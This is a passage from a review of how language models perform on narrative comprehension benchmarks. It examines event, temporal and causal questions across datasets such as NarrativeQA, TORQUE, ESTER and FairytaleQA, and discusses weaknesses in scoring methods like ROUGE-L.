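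Weighted by the number of questions in each type, the BART reader's scores average 37.1 on the two concept types, 27.3 on event components and 24.5 on event relations. On the same guess about $s$, the gap of nearly ten points between concepts and event components is almost four times its standard error. The gap of 2.8 points between event components and event relations is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The scores are good evidence that questions involving events were harder than questions about concepts, but much weaker evidence that relating two events was harder than understanding one.

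Temporal questions don't fit the conclusion. At 28.01, they score slightly higher than questions asking for a concept as an event argument, and with the BERT reader the two types score almost the same. Causal and nested questions score below temporal ones with both readers. Together they average 22.9 with BART, 4.4 points below event components, a gap of 1.8 standard errors. This is suggestive, but it comes from choosing the two lowest-scoring relation types after seeing the results.

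### Long answers and repeated names

Another problem is that ROUGE-L treats short and long answers differently. If the question is the name of Treginnis' sister, "Brenda" scores 100 and any other name scores zero. If the question is how Christopher atoned for his sin, the reference answer is "He helped Will escape and accepted the punishment". The answer "He freed Will and took the penalty himself" means the same but scores only 50. Both answers have eight words and share only "he", "Will", "and" and "the", in that order, so precision and recall are each 4/8.

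The bias can also favour answers about events, because a wrong one can earn points for common words while a wrong name earns none. The BART reader scored 24.62 when the answer was a described event and 26.76 when it was a named person, place or organisation. Names are much shorter, so a gap of only about two points suggests that length is not the whole explanation.

Doubts about ROUGE-L have grown since. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) had people grade seven newer language models' answers to 500 NarrativeQA questions. Ranking the models by ROUGE-L gave an order that had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a wide confidence interval of −0.48 to 0.42). ROUGE-L also fell when an answer's length differed greatly from the reference's. The 2021 reader probably suffered less from this, because it had learned to imitate NarrativeQA's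 short answers in training. Bonomo and colleagues mention an earlier study that found moderately high correlations for older systems whose wording resembled the references. But those correlations come from comparing different systems on the same questions. Comparing one system's scores on names with its scores on reasons also requires ROUGE-L to be equally strict with both kinds of answer.

The human score of 57.02 covers all questions together. It would help to have a separate score for each type, but Mou and colleagues don't report one. If one person's answers also scored far lower against another's on causal questions than on names, much of the system's gap between the two types would come from the scoring.

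The ranker's scores are even harder to interpret. It scores 38.47 on causal questions and 63.76 on questions about relations between concepts, but a long answer is less likely to appear in the book nearly word for word, even on the right page. Mou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their analysis can't confirm which question types are difficult for the ranker.

Names create the opposite bias. On event-argument (concept) questions, the ranker scores 62.15 but the BART reader only 27.35, which Mou and colleagues took as a sign that the reader had trouble with event structure. However, the ranker could have supplied the right name without the right scene, as the search in the 2019 study of "who" questions often did. The reader would then have been unable to tell which of several characters was meant.

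### The same reader with a plot summary

Low scores on event answers could come from the ranker, the reader or both. To test the reader alone, Mou and colleagues used the summary setting, which needs no ranker. They trained BART on all the summary questions and scored it separately on those with event answers, which they identified by looking for a verb in either of the two reference answers. BART scored 66.9 on all the test questions and 55.0 on those with event answers. The validation scores were almost the same, at 66.9 and 55.1.

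This is the study's best evidence that the reader was part of the problem, because neither missing passages nor the length of the book can explain a 12-point drop when the reader is given the summary.

The gap between event questions and the other questions is larger than 12 points, because the full set includes the event questions. Its size depends on the size of the event subset, which Mou and colleagues give as 2,796 question-answer pairs for validation and 8,248 for testing. If each pair were a separate question, the other 665 of the 3,461 validation questions would have to average about 117 to bring the overall score to 66.9, but ROUGE-L can't exceed 100. The most likely explanation is that the count includes each question twice, once with each reference answer. In that case the subset has 1,398 validation questions, about 40% of the total, and the other questions average about 75, roughly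 20 points above the event questions.

In the full-story setting the difference was much smaller, about five points. The BART reader averaged 24.6 on answers the annotators had labelled as events and 29.7 on all others. The two comparisons define event answers differently, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, the smaller difference makes sense if poor retrieval had been lowering scores for all kinds of answer. Given the evidence, the reader could supply most of the names and numbers, but it improved less on events.

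Some of the remaining gap may come from how the answers were selected and scored. A verb is only a rough sign of an event. "Because she is timid" contains one, but Mou and colleagues' scheme classes it as a state. The annotators labelled only 28% of answers as events. Answers with verbs also tend to be longer, so a correct paraphrase is more likely to lose points. The test makes a reader problem likely but doesn't measure its size. Having people mark a few hundred of the answers right or wrong would have given a better estimate.

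It also covers event answers in general, not event relations specifically. Most questions about event relations have events as answers, but the subset mixes causal, temporal and nested questions with questions about a single event, so it can't show whether BART got the cause wrong or only described the events poorly.

### What stronger models got wrong

The nine types also don't distinguish questions by how far apart their evidence is in the text. The cause and effect in a causal question may be on the same page or separated by most of the book. In a 2022 survey that shares two authors with the 2021 study, Sang and colleagues sorted tests by this distance as well as by subject. They put NarrativeQA among tests of events across a whole story, and ESTER, a dataset of causal and other event relations, among tests of events within a short stretch of text.

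*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) labels its questions in both ways. Literature students who had read the books wrote most of its 2,305 questions about 89 English novels. A single-hop question needs evidence from one place, a multi-hop question needs evidence from several, and a detail question asks about something minor. Each question also has a subject label. The next table shows accuracy by subject for two models from that study, as judged by GPT-4. The last column is from *Storyline Trees*, in which Qwen3-30B searched each novel using an outline of its plotlines and a Gemini model judged the answers.

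| Subject of the question | GPT-4 (2024), % | Claude 2.1 (2024), % | Qwen3-30B with plot outline (2026), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 65.9 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Character | 62.0 | 65.9 | 62.2 |
| Setting | 57.4 | 61.1 | 66.5 |
| Relation | 41.7 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Meaning | 32.4 | 31.6 | 54.1 |
| Times | 21.2 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| Span | 18.2 | 18.5 | 9.7 |

Every model does best or nearly best on plot questions, while scores on relation questions, which concern characters, are low. The categories don't correspond to those of 2021, so this may not be a reversal of that year's results, in which relations between concepts were the easiest type. The plot group mixes questions about what happened with questions about why, so a model could have a good average and still be weak on causes. The question writers also aimed for difficulty, and about half the questions came from templates that Wang and colleagues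 designed after testing GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for weaknesses.

Combining the two labels shows that plot questions were harder when the evidence was scattered. GPT-4 answered 69.3% of single-hop plot questions correctly but 52.5% of multi-hop ones, and Claude 2.1 answered 68.0% and 58.2%. The 2021 types could not show this difference.

The "times" questions mostly ask how many times something happens in a novel, not in what order events happen, so a model has to find and count every occurrence. They make up a fifth of the dataset and are all multi-hop, so they lower the multi-hop average considerably. GPT-4 scored 32.8% on multi-hop questions overall but over 50% on those about plot, character, setting and meaning.

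A plot outline doesn't seem to help with counting. In *Storyline Trees*, Qwen3-30B scored 9.6 points higher on plot questions with the outline, but 1.4 points lower on "times" questions, than with a rival method in which several copies of the model read different parts of the book and exchange information. Qwen3-30B is a small model by 2026 standards, so its low scores on "times" questions are a poor guide to how the strongest models would do.

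A later scheme, *LFED* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2024), does include event relations as a category. It has 1,304 multiple-choice questions, 154 of them on event relations, about 95 novels written in Chinese or translated into it. The category boundaries were again hard to agree on. Expert reviewers accepted the question writers' choice for 88% of the questions whose category they checked, and most disputes involved event relations, plot or characters' behaviour. The categories also differ from those of 2021. Yu and colleagues class a question about what a character did before another event as plot, whereas Mou and colleagues would have called it temporal. They class a question about why Amir won a kite competition in *The Kite Runner* as behaviour, although it asks for a reason. The models they tested received only the title, the question and the options, so the scores reflect what the models remembered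 or could guess and are little evidence of how well they read.

Causal questions remain few even in a test designed around them. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) introduced ChronoQA, which has 497 questions on nine stories. The causal category has 96 of them, fewer than the 126 in the 2021 sample.

Recent results on temporal questions are mixed. In the artificial part of *Oolong* (2025), a test of combining information from long inputs, temporal questions were the hardest type for models including GPT-5, but many of these questions ask for a date, and the texts are not novels. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026) reports a perfect score for a long-context model on its time-constrained and multi-hop questions about literary text. The question set is small, and the model received the range of chapters that the answer key marked as necessary, so most of the search was already done.

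## Ordering events in time, tested on short texts from 2020 to 2026

In the 2021 sample, models scored about the same on temporal questions as on questions about a single event. Poor retrieval probably lowered both scores, so the comparison can't show whether the models could put events in order. Short passages test that ability better because they leave almost nothing to retrieve.

### TORQUE and its paired questions

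*TORQUE* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contains 21,200 questions, written by paid workers, about the order of events in about 3,200 two-sentence passages from news articles. A typical question is "What happened before the snow started?" The answer lists every event in the passage that fits, so it may contain several events or none.

Some of these questions are too easy. Given "He ate his breakfast and went out", a program can answer "What happened after he ate his breakfast?" by naming the only other event. So the workers also wrote contrast questions, which change a word or two of the original question to change its answer. For example, "What happened before he ate his breakfast?" has no answer in the passage, and a program that ignores "before" will get it wrong.

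Programs of the time ignored whether a question asked about before, during or after an event. Ning and colleagues gave a version of BERT, trained on a later edition of SQuAD, a passage about heavy snow and a landslide that trapped a woman. They asked what happened before, while and after she was trapped, and the model answered "a landslide" all three times.

Training on TORQUE itself helped, but the best model still scored well below a person. That model, RoBERTa-large, listed exactly the right events for 51.1% of the test questions, while a member of the team who answered 100 of them scored 84.5%. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct list, but the model was also behind on F1, which does (75.2 against 95.3). The gap was widest on groups of contrast questions, where the model did well on every question in 34.5% of groups, compared with 82.5% for the person. Collecting more questions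 would probably not have closed the gap, since training on half the data gave nearly the same score.

Zhang, Chen and May (2021), in *Salience-Aware Event Chain Modeling for Narrative Understanding*, gave RoBERTa-large extra training on lists of a passage's most important events. Exact match on the validation questions rose from 50.1% to 51.2%, and to 54.8% when they replaced RoBERTa with GPT-2. Lists that followed the order of the text and lists that followed the estimated order in which the events happened gave almost the same result (51.0% and 51.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the passages have too few events for the order to matter.

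Fiction was no easier than news. Han, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Enhanced Event Temporal Relation Extraction for Story Understanding*, tested BERT on five-sentence stories about everyday events. It reached an F1 of only 0.519 at identifying how pairs of events were related in time. The score is low partly because the annotators did not mark every pair that has a relation.

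### Allen's thirteen relations

Earlier tests mostly used a fixed set of labels such as "before" and "after". Ning and colleagues preferred plain questions because they can cover more. In a sample of 200 TORQUE questions, 94 asked about something that fixed labels relating two stretches of time can't express, such as what *might* happen after an election. The advantage of fixed labels is that they can be used in calculations.

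The computer scientist James Allen published the standard set of temporal relations in 1983. Each event occupies an interval with a start and an end, and any two intervals stand in exactly one of 13 relations. Six of the relations have a converse, which is the same relation seen from the other event.

| Relation of A to B | Converse | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| before | after | A ends, and B starts after a gap |
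| meets | met by | A ends exactly when B starts |
| overlaps | overlapped by | A starts first, B starts before A ends, and A ends before B does |
| starts | started by | Both start together, and A ends first |
| during | contains | A starts after B and ends before B |
| finishes | finished by | Both end together, and A starts after B |
| equals | (itself) | Both start together and end together |

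Composition is the rule for combining two relations to get a third. Suppose that a courtship (A) ends before a battle (B), and that the battle takes place during a war (C). Write $a^-$ and $a^+$ for the start and end of A, and likewise for the others. "A before B" means $a^+<b^-$, and "B during C" means $c^-<b^-$ and $b^+<c^+$. Putting these together gives

$$a^+<b^-<b^+<c^+$$

so the courtship ends before the war does. That rules out eight of the 13 relations, all of which require A to end at the same time as C or later. The start of the war is less certain, because all the premises require is that it comes before the battle. Five possibilities remain:

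- The courtship is over before the war breaks out (before).
- It ends at the moment the war breaks out (meets).
- It is under way when the war breaks out (overlaps).
- It begins at the same moment as the war (starts).
- It begins and ends within the war (during).

A reader who knows both premises therefore still can't tell whether the couple met in peacetime. Of the 169 possible compositions of two relations, 97 give a single answer and the other 72 leave more than one possible, as in this case. If A is before B and B is after C, any of the 13 relations could hold between A and C.

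A complete timeline also has to cover a great many pairs. With $n$ events there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Seventeen events make 136 pairs, while 1,000 events make 499,500. Even 1,000 is a low count for a novel. The short narratives in the study described next have about one marked event for every 13 or 14 words, and at that density a novel of 100,000 words would have some 7,400 events and over 27 million pairs. Nobody would ask a model to write all of these out, but a question about a novel can concern any one of them.

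### A complete timeline for each of 360 narratives

The most detailed recent test is the October 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues, which uses the 360 short narratives cited earlier as evidence that texts often tell events out of order. Most are personal stories set in Bangladesh, and only 22 mention a year or a day of the month. The median narrative has 17 marked events. Sakhawat and colleagues labelled every pair of events within the same narrative, 101,880 pairs in total, with one of Allen's relations.

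Five language models received each passage with a list of its events and had to give the whole network of relations in one answer. The answer was a square table with one row and one column per event and a relation symbol in every cell, so it covered each pair twice, once in each order. Only the upper half was scored. The lower half was used to check whether the model's answers were consistent.

None of the five models is its maker's strongest. Most are small, cheap versions, and the whole experiment cost $8.84, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do. Four of the models could reason at medium effort before answering, but Mistral-Nemo had no such option.

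The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 13 relations, which counts rare relations as much as common ones. Accuracy is misleading because "before" is the right answer for 60.7% of the pairs. A program that always answers "before" would have an accuracy of 0.607 but a macro-F1 of 0.058, because its F1 would be 0.755 on that relation and zero on the other twelve.

| System | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, all pairs | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy, answered pairs |
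|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.481 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.345 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.607 |

Four models beat the trivial program on macro-F1, but none matched its accuracy. The main reason is that missing answers counted as wrong, and even the best model left 40% of the pairs without a usable answer (fourth column).

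### Rows with one symbol too many

The models had written most of the answers that were counted as missing. A row for 17 events needs 17 symbols, and if it had 18, the scoring program couldn't match symbols to events and discarded the whole row. 18.3% of DeepSeek's rows and 33.0% of GPT-6-Luna's had the wrong number of symbols. Of DeepSeek's faulty rows, 77.5% were off by exactly one.

Sakhawat and colleagues later wrote a second scoring program, the recovery parser, to recover usable relations from these rows. Suppose a row should have relations to five other events, but the model wrote six: before, before, before, before, after, after. Whichever one is surplus, the first three relations must be "before" and the last must be "after", so only the fourth is in doubt. The recovery parser lines up the row with the five expected cells, once from the left and once from the right, and keeps the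 cells where the two results agree. It then fills some of the remaining gaps from the other half of the table, where the model had given a relation for the same two events in reverse order.

This required no new answers from the models and raised the share of pairs answered from 0.600 to 0.836 for DeepSeek and from 0.481 to 0.870 for GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy rose from 0.350 to 0.580. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.023 above the trivial program's, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of DeepSeek's deficit in accuracy therefore came from counting symbols, which is unrelated to understanding a story.

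Macro-F1 improved much less, from 0.270 to 0.301 for DeepSeek and from 0.215 to 0.243 for GPT-6-Luna. DeepSeek's macro-F1 was still only 0.349 on the pairs it answered in well-formed rows. Formatting explains why the models fell behind a program that always answers "before", but not their poor performance on the other relations.

### More events, more errors

The models left a larger share of pairs unanswered when passages had more events. In passages with 8 to 15 events, the three models with the most complete tables answered at least 96.8% of the pairs. In passages with more than 40, DeepSeek answered 33.6% and GPT-6-Luna 9.9%. Some of DeepSeek's answers for these long passages were also cut off at the output limit.

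The answers that the models did give were also less accurate in passages with more events. DeepSeek's accuracy on answered pairs fell from 0.823 in the passages with the fewest events to 0.686 in those with the most, and GPT-6-Luna's fell from 0.803 to 0.587. Malformed rows can't directly explain the drop, since this measure excludes them. The cause is hard to identify because a passage with more events requires a bigger table and may also have a more complicated plot.

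When Sakhawat and colleagues put the number of events and the number of words into one statistical model, only the number of events predicted scores, and it did so for all four main models. This fits the idea that keeping track of many events is hard in itself, even in a short text. The longest passage had only 1,279 words, so the result does not show that length is harmless in a novel.

### Overlaps

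The models recognised some relations far better than others. DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 for "before", 0.56 for "after" and around 0.40 for "during" and "contains". For "overlaps" and "overlapped by", no model exceeded 0.07.

An overlap depends on when events end, which stories rarely mention. In "She was still packing when the taxi arrived", the packing started before the taxi arrived, but the reader has to guess whether it ended before the taxi drove off. In most of its mistakes on overlaps, DeepSeek got only one of the four comparisons between starts and ends wrong. The two overlap relations cover only 2.5% of the pairs, so their scores are less certain than the others.

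Some of the answers in the key are also doubtful. Sakhawat and colleagues have not yet measured annotator agreement across the collection, so nobody knows how well people would score.

In 32 passages, the key contains chains in which A meets B, B meets C and A meets C. This is impossible, because B starts as A ends and lasts until C starts, so A should be labelled "before" C. Merging "meets" into "before" hardly changed the results (DeepSeek scored 0.283), so these errors don't explain the low scores.

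### Flashbacks and the order of telling

The test also shows that models rely on the order in which a text narrates events. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.543 on before-and-after pairs that the passage tells in order and 0.415 on pairs it tells in reverse. About three-quarters of the wrong answers that DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini gave on reversed pairs followed the order of telling.

But the models could also use the order in which the prompt listed the events, so Sakhawat and colleagues varied the list order and the narration order separately. When both matched the true order, DeepSeek was right on 0.909 of the pairs it answered. When only one was reversed, it did just as well, at about 0.92. When both were reversed, it fell to 0.739, and GPT-6-Luna fell to 0.711. Gemini did badly whenever the list was reversed, regardless of the narration order, so it was probably relying on the list.

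People asking about a novel don't normally supply a list of its events. The result of about 0.92 for a flashback with a helpful list may therefore be too optimistic, since the list shows the right order. For doubly reversed pairs, the list shows the wrong order, so those lower figures may be too pessimistic. The result for a plain question about a flashback probably falls between the two. In a statistical test, the further drop from the double reversal was clear for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen but could have been chance for GPT-6-Luna.

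Flashbacks in film seem to be harder still. On *NEST* (2026), a test of event relations in long videos, five of seven models scored zero on relations involving flashbacks, and the best reached an F1 of 28.57%. Several of the models that scored zero did better on event relations in general. The models also had to interpret images, so the result is only loosely comparable with a test on text.

### With dates and without them

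Ordering events is much easier when the dates are available. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen (2025) asked models to sort events they knew about from pretraining. GPT-5 made no mistakes on lists of any length at medium or high reasoning effort, but at low effort it got worse as the lists grew. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the older models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 struggled even with pairs of major historical events. They were right only about half the time on whether one event came before the other, which is no better than guessing.

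Stories more often use phrases like "two years later". Sun, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Time Tells*, had models and people put sentences from short biographies in order. In one set the dates were explicit, and in the other the researchers had replaced some of them with relative phrases. DeepSeek-Reasoner correctly ordered all the sentences in 63% of the dated passages and 60% of the mixed ones, while GPT-4 fell from 60% to 42%. The three human annotators each scored 56% on the dated passages and between 30% and 42% on the mixed ones.

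The two sets contain different passages, and the dated set has only 30, so a seven-point lead over the annotators there amounts to two passages. The result for mixed passages is more interesting because it suggests that a model trained to reason can handle relative time better than a person working through the same sentences, at least when there are only a few events to sort.

Sun and colleagues also hid one year in each passage, and scores fell sharply. No model ordered more than one of the 30 dated passages correctly, and none ordered any of the mixed ones correctly. They concluded that models depend heavily on explicit dates. But each passage still had three of its four dates, so a program that sorted those three events and placed the fourth at random would get the whole order right a quarter of the time. The models scored far lower, which suggests a fault in the test. The sample question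 also has two events from 1961, so it has no single right order.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

Temporal relations constrain one another, so researchers can catch some errors without an answer key. If a model's table has A before B, it should also have B after A. In the 2026 study, DeepSeek broke this rule for 0.3% of the pairs it had answered in both orders, and Qwen for 37.6%.

A consistent timeline can still be incorrect. DeepSeek was still wrong on 24.7% of the pairs it answered. The program that always answers "before" produces a perfectly consistent timeline, with the events in the order of the list, but it is wrong on nearly two-fifths of the pairs.

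Forcing the answers to be consistent did little good either. Sakhawat and colleagues used a solver to find a consistent timeline that kept as many of each model's answers as possible. DeepSeek's accuracy over all pairs rose from 0.452 to 0.591, but almost entirely because the solver filled in pairs that DeepSeek had left blank. Filling every blank with "before" instead raised accuracy to 0.702. On the pairs that DeepSeek had answered, the solver changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

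The errors were also rarely failures to infer one relation from others. For 88.7% of the pairs in an average passage, the right relation can be inferred by combining two others in a single step. A model that was bad at this would often get the two premises right and the conclusion wrong, but such cases made up at most 4.4% of errors on events two or more sentences apart. When a model got a pair right, it had usually got suitable premises right too. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that models go wrong when they extract the relations from the text. Their figures would also fit a model that puts one event in the wrong place and so gets every pair that includes it wrong. In DeepSeek's answers, the event involved in the most errors accounted for 31.2% of a passage's errors on average.

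### The same question with "before" and "after" exchanged

Consistency is easier to test with two questions than with a whole table. A model that answers yes to "Did they marry before they moved to Maine?" should answer no when "before" is changed to "after". Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2024 on groups of such questions. GPT-4o made at least one mistake in 20.1% of the groups on a test with explicitly described events, and in 27.0% on a test with events that a short story only implies. For the much smaller Llama-3 8B, the rates were 57.6% and 75.2%.

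Kim and Hwang call this rate "inconsistency," but it includes cases where a model gets both questions wrong and its answers are therefore consistent. On the first test, GPT-4o answered 86.4% of the individual questions correctly. If every group in that test is a pair, GPT-4o must have got both questions wrong in about 7% of the pairs, which is roughly a third of those counted as inconsistent.

Their remedy was to have the model write the opposite question, answer it too, and then reconsider the original. This cut GPT-4o's failure rate to 8.0% on the first test and 17.6% on the second. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the first rate less, to 17.4%, and raised the second to 32.4%. That finding may not carry over to newer models, which developers train to reason before they answer.

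Models were still sensitive to wording in 2026. In *Temporal Token Matters*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced this sensitivity to a small number of attention heads, the components of a transformer that control which earlier tokens it draws on at each step. The heads that mattered most for ordering events attended either to words such as "before" and "after" or to the punctuation and markers that divide up the prompt. Adjusting the strength of this attention improved the models' answers. A model can apparently interpret both events correctly and still answer wrongly because it gives too little weight to the word that relates them.

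### Writing the timeline first

When a model is asked about one pair of events at a time, nothing ensures that its answers are consistent with each other. *Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025) compares this method with asking GPT-4o to label every pair at once. Its new dataset, OmniTemp, contains 30 news summaries of about 500 words, each with 15 to 18 main events. The four labels (before, after, equal and vague) apply only to when events start, which makes the task much easier than using Allen's full set of relations.

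| How GPT-4o produced the relations | F1 | Contradictions per document |
|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 67.2 | 29 |
| All pairs at once | 62.3 | 10 |
| A timeline in prose, then all pairs | 68.5 | 7 |
| The same, with a majority vote over five runs | 72.4 | 9 |
| The same five runs, with consistency enforced | 74.5 | 0 |

Asking the model for everything at once removed most of the contradictions but lowered the score. Having it first describe the sequence of events in ordinary prose raised the score by 6.2 points, but brought no gain on another dataset, which covers only events in the same or neighbouring sentences. The best conventional system, trained on labelled examples, scored 80.7.

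Enforcing consistency helped here by about two points, but in the 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues it did almost nothing for the pairs that the models had answered. This is probably because five runs give a measure of the model's confidence in each answer. If it answered "before" five times for one pair and only three times for another, a solver that has to change one of those answers can change the second. The 2026 study had only one run per model, so its solver could not compare answers in this way.

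The pair-by-pair method also cost $0.70 and took seven minutes per summary, compared with $0.03 and one minute for a single request. At the same price per pair, ordering 1,000 events would cost about $3,000, even if each request still contained only 500 words of text.

The two studies differ on whether nearby or distant events in a text are harder to label. When GPT-4o labelled all the OmniTemp pairs at once without writing a timeline, it scored about ten points lower on events in separate parts of the summary than on events in the same or neighbouring sentences. In the 2026 study, DeepSeek's error rate was higher for nearby events (0.608) than for distant ones (0.510). Sakhawat and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the labels, because events close together in the text more often meet, overlap or share a start, while distant events are usually labelled simply as before or after.

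## Causes and events within events, tested on short stories from 2021 to 2026

A correct timeline doesn't explain why events happened. In *TellMeWhy*, Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021) tested models on five-sentence stories. In one, Rudy is convinced that all bottled water tastes the same. He goes to the store, buys several brands, sets them on a table and spends hours tasting them. The order of events is obvious, but the reader has to infer that he bought several brands to compare them.

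Events in fiction often happen because of characters' motives. Sang and colleagues note that a story may leave these motives implicit, and that writers are free to ignore how causes work in the real world. A model therefore has to infer ordinary reasons that the story doesn't state, and accept strange ones that it does. In a long book, the motive may also appear much farther from the action than it would in a short story. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that finds the scene where a character makes a decision but misses the earlier exchange that prompted it.

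### Direct causes and enabling events

A direct cause is enough to bring about its effect, while an enabling event only makes the effect possible. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, illustrate enablement with a narrator who walks into an interview room and notices that the panel is twice the expected size. Walking in made it possible to notice the panel but didn't guarantee it. If the narrator had tripped on a cable and fallen, the trip would have been a direct cause of the fall.

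*ESTER* (Han, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) labels the two kinds of link separately. Its 6,018 questions, written by paid workers, are about passages of three or four sentences from news articles. The examples below all come from one passage about European aid to Albania.

| Relation | Definition | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | According to the passage, one event makes the other certain | What led to the premier's meeting with EU officials? Europe's plan to get Albania back on its feet | 2,596 |
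| Conditional | One event helps to bring about the other but doesn't guarantee it | What could follow the dispatch of a multinational force? Albania's recovery | 1,275 |
| Counterfactual | One event may happen if the other does not | What would happen if Europe didn't support Albania? The president's overthrow | 428 |
| Sub-event | One event is part of a larger one | What did the rescue efforts include? Sending troops, bringing in aid | 941 |
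| Coreference | Two descriptions refer to the same event | What does "pull Albania back from the brink" refer to? Getting the country back on its feet | 778 |

The best generative model, UnifiedQA-large, named a correct event in its first answer 83.5% of the time. Two of the researchers did so on all 100 questions they answered together. The model's F1 score was 63.3, compared with 79.6 for the researchers. Exact match is too strict to be much use here, because only 36.0% of the researchers' own answers matched the key exactly, compared with 22.1% of the model's.

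Models did best on ESTER's causal and conditional questions, whereas causal questions were among the lowest-scoring in the 2021 sample from NarrativeQA. Training probably explains part of the difference, because these two types made up about 65% of ESTER's training questions. ESTER's design explains more of it, because every answer must be a stretch of the passage. The test therefore contains no unstated causes, and the cause is never more than a few sentences away.

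Direct causes and enabling events are hard to tell apart in practice. Han and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about whether a question was causal or conditional, and Johnson and colleagues merged direct cause and enablement into one label before analysing their data. Even the Albanian example is doubtful, since the premier could have refused to attend the meeting. Similarly, a motive in fiction usually explains what a character did without making it certain, so an answer to a "why" question will rarely meet ESTER's definition of a cause.

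### "Why" questions about five-sentence stories

TellMeWhy allows answers that are not in the text. Lal and colleagues used templates to turn sentences into questions, so that "Cam ordered a pizza" became "Why did Cam order a pizza?" Three people then answered each question in their own words. The dataset has 30,519 questions on 9,636 stories. For 28.8% of them, at least two of the three people could not find the answer in the story. That share rose to 55.0% when the question was about the first action in a story, since nothing comes before it to explain it. (Cam was hungry.)

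People word such answers very differently. On average, the three answers to a question shared only about 26% of their words. Lal and colleagues had three people rate each model answer because ROUGE-L and the other automatic scores they tried were poor predictors of whether people considered an answer valid. The models of 2021 did far worse than people, partly because they copied from the story, which can work only when the story states the reason. A fine-tuned T5 model took at least 90% of its words from the story in 59% of its answers, compared with 35% for people.

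Larger models reduced the gap quickly. In *Using Commonsense Knowledge to Answer Why-Questions*, Lal, Tandon and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, with and without commonsense inferences from a program called COMET. For example, given a sentence about a woman who is excited to try bright red hair, COMET generates the inference that she wants to be fashionable. Raters scored each answer from −2 to 2.

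| Source of the answers | Valid, all questions (%) | Valid, unstated answers (%) | Average rating, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 61 | 42 | 0.58 |
| T5-base with COMET | 73 | 61 | 0.91 |
| T5-11B | 84 | 75 | 1.21 |
| GPT-3 | 83 | 80 | 1.17 |
| GPT-3 with COMET | 87 | 85 | 1.32 |
| People | 99 | 97 | 1.35 |

T5-11B is about 50 times the size of T5-base, and GPT-3 is about 16 times the size of T5-11B. T5-base scored 19 points lower on questions with unstated answers, while GPT-3 scored only three points lower, although it was not trained on the dataset. The commonsense hints also helped T5-base most on these questions. Both results suggest that the small models had trouble with them largely because they lacked everyday knowledge.

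GPT-3 with COMET had an average rating almost as high as people's, even though 13% of its answers were invalid, compared with 1% of people's. Its other answers must therefore have been rated highly. Lal and colleagues found that models were weakest at using knowledge about characters' goals. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and models have since improved so much that the gap is probably smaller today.

### Fairy tales, with human scores for each type of question

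The stories in FairytaleQA are longer, averaging about 2,200 tokens. For *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, Xu, Ritchie and colleagues (2022) had five people with training in education, psychology or cognitive science read 278 tales and write 10,580 questions. About 28% of the questions are causal, such as why two mice came tumbling in (the cat was chasing them). Another 9% ask for an outcome, such as what happened to Timmy after he got into a hamper. The hamper took him to the garden, so getting in enabled the journey but didn't directly cause it.

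A second person answered the test questions to provide a human score for each question type. The next table shows ROUGE-L scores for people and for two versions of BART, the reader model from the 2021 book system.

| Question type | BART trained on NarrativeQA | BART trained on FairytaleQA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 69.1 | 75.7 | 86.4 |
| Setting | 68.3 | 69.6 | 75.5 |
| Action | 55.9 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
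| Causal | 44.7 | 43.2 | 58.9 |
| Outcome | 40.9 | 48.6 | 57.4 |
| Feeling | 30.1 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| Prediction | 27.5 | 30.0 | 36.6 |

These human scores help show whether a low score comes from a hard question or from the scoring method, which the 2021 study of NarrativeQA could not do. BART trained on FairytaleQA scored 32.5 points lower on causal questions than on character questions, but people also scored 27.5 points lower. People presumably understood a children's story, so most of BART's drop probably comes from the way ROUGE-L scores longer, freer answers. ROUGE-L must also account for some of the low causal score in 2021.

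On the test questions, BART was still 15.7 points behind people on causal questions, its largest gap on any type. The true gap is wider because, as in NarrativeQA, people had only one reference answer to match. Training on fairy tales raised BART's score on every type except causal, and Xu and colleagues suggest that NarrativeQA had already given it plenty of practice with causal questions. On the validation questions, the gap was larger for outcomes (22.2 points) than for causes (14.8). The outcome gap was only 8.8 points on the test questions, which shows how much scores can vary for question types with fewer questions.

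FairytaleQA also labels answers as explicit or implicit. BART's score fell from 62.0 on explicit answers to 28.6 on implicit ones, and people's scores fell just as steeply, from 75.0 to 33.0. Xu and colleagues conclude that implicit questions are harder for both. Differences in wording are at least as likely to explain the drop, because explicit answers are phrases taken from the text, while two people who infer the same reason will rarely phrase it the same way.

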